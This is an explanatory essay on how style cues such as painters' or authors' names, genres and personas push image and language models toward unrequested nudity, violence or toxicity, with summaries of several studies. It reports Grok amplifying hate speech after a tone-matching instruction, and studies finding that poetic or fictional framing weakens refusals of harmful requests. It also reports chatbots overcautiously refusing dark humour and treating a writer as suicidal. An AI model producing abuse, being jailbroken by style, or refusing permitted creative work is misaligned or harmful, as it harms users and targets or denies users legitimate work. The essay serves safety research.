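| Output classifier | The finished picture | 91.8% accuracy when told what to look for; OpenAI's image check caught 87.3% of rule-breaking images | May withhold permitted nudes, but has little reason to block the artist's other work |
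| Prompt and image checks together (OpenAI) | The request and the finished picture | Caught 96.1% of rule-breaking images | The prompt check can refuse requests that would have given acceptable pictures |

For a hosted service, the image check is the best main defence against style cues, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on how the model or a classifier interprets the painter's name. If the check finds nudity the user didn't ask for, the service could redraw the picture with a method such as Safe Latent Diffusion at a stronger setting and check the new version, rather than refuse the request. If a name led to nudity in 30 of 100 pictures, only those 30 would need the extra work and risk losing some of the style.

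The developer of a downloadable model can't rely on this arrangement, since whoever runs the model decides whether to keep the checks. Data filtering and erasure therefore matter more, even though they make the model worse at art. Developers who use them should test the model on painters' names as well as on words for nudity, and should check whether it still produces the painters' clothed figures and landscapes in the right style.

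## The same effect in language models

A language model shows the same effect if naming a writer, genre or style makes its text sexual, violent or abusive when the user didn't ask for that. A fair test would keep the rest of the request harmless and change only the style cue. For example, researchers could ask a model to write a picnic scene in the style of a horror novelist, then in the style of "a novelist", and count how often blood appears in each version.

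Much of the research on style and safety tests whether disguising an already harmful request in a particular style makes a model more willing to answer it. The picnic prompt is different because it is harmless without its style cue. Nobody seems to have published the picnic comparison for a current model and authors' names, so the evidence comes from experiments that partly resemble it.

### Harmless openings and toxic continuations

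*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment, on models that came before ChatGPT and could only continue a piece of text. The researchers took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. The Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that other researchers later ran on image prompts, scored 77,272 of these prompts below 0.5, which the researchers counted as non-toxic. Each model then wrote 25 short continuations per prompt.

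| Model | Non-toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation | Toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web setting | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 44% | 82% |

These percentages are high partly because each model produced 25 continuations per opening, and a single toxic one was enough to count. If every non-toxic opening had the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would mean that about 2.6% of single continuations were toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 is about 0.48. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because some openings were much riskier than others.

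The choice of sentences also raised the rates. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 21,744 of their openings were, so at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" openings must have come from sentences that turned toxic in the second half. Like the image prompts collected from Lexica, many of these openings were in the test because they had already led to something bad.

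The openings that led every model to produce toxic text were either toxic themselves or ended with a hint of what might follow, such as an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase. None of this involves an author's name, but CTRL comes close to a test of genre because its users put a code before the text to say what kind of writing should follow. With no opening at all, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the code for general web pages. With a non-toxic opening, the difference shrank to 44% against 50%, so the words of the opening seem to have mattered more than the genre.

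Attempts to fix GPT-2 had results similar to those for image generators. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs only lowered its toxicity rate on non-toxic openings from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered the rate to 23%, and further training on toxic text raised it to 77%.

Later work used the same prompts. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a larger language model, reports that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompt, but that even low-toxicity prompts were very likely to produce some toxic text. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones on 1,200 of the toxic prompts. This is a reasonable test of how models react to provocation, though the harmless prompts would show more about the effect of style cues.

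### Personas assigned to ChatGPT

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, came closer to testing the effect of a name. They told the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to copy the writing style and vocabulary of each of 90 personas. Sixty-nine were historical or public figures, 12 were common first names, and nine were descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person". The model then wrote opinions of countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and continued 2,000 of the web openings.

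| Persona | Toxicity when asked for something negative | Toxicity when continuing web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The first column contains the paper's best-known result, a rise of up to six times. But those requests asked for something negative, and the researchers kept the most toxic of five replies each time, so the column mostly shows how much a persona makes the model comply with unpleasant requests. The second column is closer to the effect of a style cue, and there naming a type of public figure raised the score by at most 0.07.

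The researchers also tried a neutral request to say something about each subject. The mean score was 0.17, and more than 8% of the replies scored above 0.5, although the request didn't ask for abuse. This is the fairest comparison in the study, but the choice of personas complicates it. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which reused the 90 personas, lists seven plainly negative ones, such as "a hateful person", which is nearly 8% of the total. Choosing a persona like that is close to asking for hate, so if the neutral figures cover all the personas, those seven could account for many of the toxic replies.

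Named figures clearly made a difference in the negative requests. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and found a correlation of 0.7 between the "bad" rating and the toxicity of the imitation. This suggests the model used what it had learned about the person as well as how they spoke. The correlation doesn't show that the imitations were accurate, and attributing an abusive opinion to a real person who never expressed it could damage their reputation.

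Liu and colleagues repeated the design in Chinese with Qwen-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 4.5 Turbo and Hunyuan-Standard, and collected over 1.4 million replies. Personas still raised toxicity, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Dictators from the first millennium raised DeepSeek's score by nearly 0.40 and Qwen's by about 0.135, while several types of leader had no clear effect on Hunyuan, which also refused far more often. These estimates combine six prompt wordings, four of them requests for something negative.

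The study's largest increase in toxicity was more than 40-fold, when Ernie was prompted to say something good as "a dreadful person". Ernie's normal score for that request was close to zero, which inflates the ratio. For example, a score of 0.4 is 40 times a baseline of 0.01 but only 4 times a baseline of 0.1, though the resulting text is equally toxic.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy on Qwen's 1,000 most toxic replies. Either another model or Qwen itself criticised each reply, and Qwen then rewrote it, up to three times when it was its own critic. The median toxicity score fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.1–0.3, and Ernie was a better critic than Qwen. Some of that fall would probably have happened without criticism, because the researchers picked replies with extreme scores, and a fresh attempt at the same request would usually have scored lower.

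### When a chatbot copied the tone around it

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. In the explanation from Grok's account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the company said it had tested the instructions separately and traced the problem to three of them, including one to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. As a result, Grok reinforced hate speech already in the thread.

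An instruction to match someone's tone is a style cue, and this one led to abuse that it didn't request. But other instructions contributed. Another of the three instructions was not to be afraid of offending people, and Czopek reports that xAI had also recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The hateful material was also in the conversation, so Grok didn't have to supply it from memory, whereas an image generator does when it adds a painter's usual subjects.

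### Styles wrapped around harmful requests

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety tests and made a second version of each, removing any words about the form of the answer and leaving only the harmful core. They gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core alone. Other studies have also found that asking for verse, fiction or another distinctive form can weaken a model's refusals.

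The newest models in this sample date from early 2025, so the result may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. Within the sample, neither larger nor newer models were reliably less affected. The effect was stronger in models that paid more attention to the words about form than to the harmful core (rank correlation 0.456).

The proposed explanation also involves a learned association. Developers train chat models on many ordinary requests for lists, poems and other forms of text. A model may come to associate those forms with harmless requests, and so become less likely to refuse a harmful request that uses one of them. A painter's name, by contrast, causes trouble because the model associates it with the unwanted content itself.

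Xiao and colleagues' defence, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples written in the same style as the rest of the training data. In their main tests, they added 50 such examples to 10,000 ordinary ones. When they trained three models on poems without safety examples, the models' compliance with harmful requests for poems rose by 28 to 39 percentage points. With SafeStyle, compliance fell by 0.6 to 5 points. With the same number of safety examples in mixed styles, it rose by 8 to 19 points.

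SafeStyle trains a model to recognise a harmful request in any form, so it wouldn't directly help with a harmless request that contains a style cue. Refusing to write the picnic scene would be over-blocking. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could adapt the idea by adding examples in which the request names an author whose work is violent and the answer keeps the author's style without the violence.

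### Dark genres and villains

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations that users of a free ChatGPT interface had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. About 34% asked for fiction, and 27% of those were sexually explicit. A small group, 2% of the fiction users, was responsible for more than 80% of the conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share asking for fiction fell to 7.1%.

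These figures measure what users asked for, not how often a style cue added sexual content. But many users repeated a story request with small changes, so these logs, like DiffusionDB, may contain pairs of prompts that differ only in a genre or an author's name.

In an older audit, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from episode summaries for 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts and 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts, and was more likely to flag crime, fantasy and animation. The summaries described the plots, so a murder in a crime script may have come from the summary rather than the model's associations with the genre. The tool also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows. The models may have written tamer versions, although the full-length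 real scripts also contained more material to flag.

Safety training can also make a model's writing too mild for its genre. Comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that chatbots avoided offensive or dark material. One who writes dark humour said the model wouldn't produce any because it seemed to treat the writer as suicidal.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 800 fictional characters, divided equally into four moral levels. Chat models played each character in a scene, and another language model deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones. Letting the models reason first didn't help them play villains better.

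The scores measure how well a model stays in character, so a low score for a villain doesn't mean the text was safe. In one scene, two manipulative rulers should have subtly tried to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 instead had them trade insults and threats, and one began to shove and grab the other. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary hostility.

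Playing a villain can still lead a chatbot to write unsafe text, and *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), a study of role-playing chatbots, warns of that risk. The same model can have both problems, writing a bland villain for one user and an abusive one for another, depending on the character, the instructions and the developer's training.

### Where the comparison with images works

Language models pick up associations much as image generators do. A model that learns to predict the next word in horror stories will learn that certain sentences tend to come before a death, just as an image model learns which captions tend to accompany nudes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence from inside GPT-4o. Researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recurring patterns, and found one they call a "toxic persona". It was linked to words about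 killing and attacks, and appeared consistently in passages with distinct characters. They found it in the version of the model before any chat training, so the model must have learned it from ordinary text. However, the pattern represents a type of character, and the finding doesn't show that an author's name would activate it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to exaggeration. Guidance can turn a 30% association between a painter and nudity into 90%, because it multiplies whatever the name changes. Ordinary text generation has no such step. Its most common setting is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. In a simplified choice between two options, a temperature T gives each one a weight of

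p^(1/T)

where p is its original probability. Suppose that a certain author's name gives a scene a 30% chance of turning violent. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 30%. At 0.5 the weights are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.7² = 0.49, so the chance falls to about 16%. A lower temperature makes the more likely option even more likely, and here that is the peaceful scene. Real stories involve thousands of smaller choices, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a moderate association need not grow in text as it does in pictures.

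The biggest difference is that a chat model can interpret the request. It can work out that a user wants an author's style but not the murders in the author's books, ask if it is unsure, refuse, or write the piece without the violence. The first Stable Diffusion models could do none of this, although image services that use a language model to plan the picture now can. In a small example from Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5 imitated a novelist and then asked whether the user would prefer a longer, novelistic paragraph or a short poetic fragment. It could ask about violence in the same way.

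Text also makes it easier to specify style and content separately. The instructions in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) supply 20 excerpts to show an author's voice, then state what the new passage should be about. This leaves much less for the model to fill in with the author's plots than a name alone does.

Genres are harder to separate from their content. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) includes exercises in which GPT-4 retold a short incident on a crowded bus in different styles. The version that avoided a particular letter was still set on a bus. In the science fiction version, the bus became a shuttle on a space station and a passenger's coat became a space jacket, but the quarrel and the advice about an extra button remained. A horror version might change the events as well as the setting.

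### A pastiche of Edgar Allan Poe

Poe is a useful test because his stories contain murder and mutilation but also have a very recognisable voice. Suppose a user asks for a story in his style about a village cake contest. The subject has nothing to do with violence, so it serves the same purpose as the teapot in the test for painters.

| Feature of Poe's horror stories | Style or content | In the cake story |
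|---|---|---|
| A narrator who keeps insisting that he is sane | Style | He explains why his interest in a rival's sponge is perfectly reasonable |
| Dashes, repetition and sudden exclamations | Style | Unchanged |
| Slowly rising dread | Mostly style | He waits for the judges' verdict |
| Preoccupation with death and decay | Some of each | He broods over mould and stale crumbs |
| Murder and mutilation | Content | Left out |

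Most readers would still recognise the style as Poe's without the last row. If a model has the narrator kill his rival, it has added something the user didn't request, though the killing is arguably faithful to Poe. That justification is much stronger when the user asks only for "a Poe story" and gives no subject, as with a prompt that contains only a painter's name. It doesn't hold if the story is for a class of seven-year-olds.

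Some authors' style is harder to separate from their subject matter. If a novelist is famous for describing terrible injuries in a flat voice, the voice is part of the style, but much of its effect depends on the injuries. A description of a collapsed cake in the same voice would probably read as parody. A user who wants a serious imitation may therefore need some violence, and the model has to decide how much detail the provider's rules allow.

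Imitating an author's vocabulary can also trigger content filters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), an expert reader judged an imitation by its fragments, parentheses, slang, wry voice, and particular words associated with the author. None of these features requires a violent or sexual event. But if an author's usual slang includes swear words or sexual terms, an automatic checker could flag a faithful imitation even when the scene is harmless.

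The three-way comparison suggested earlier for painters' names would also work for the cake story. The prompts would ask for the style of Poe, of a gentler writer from the same period, or of "a nineteenth-century writer". One group of readers would mark any violence, and another would guess the author. Both judgements matter because a model can avoid violence by dropping the style. A story with no violence that readers couldn't recognise as Poe's style would be safe but would meet only half of the request.
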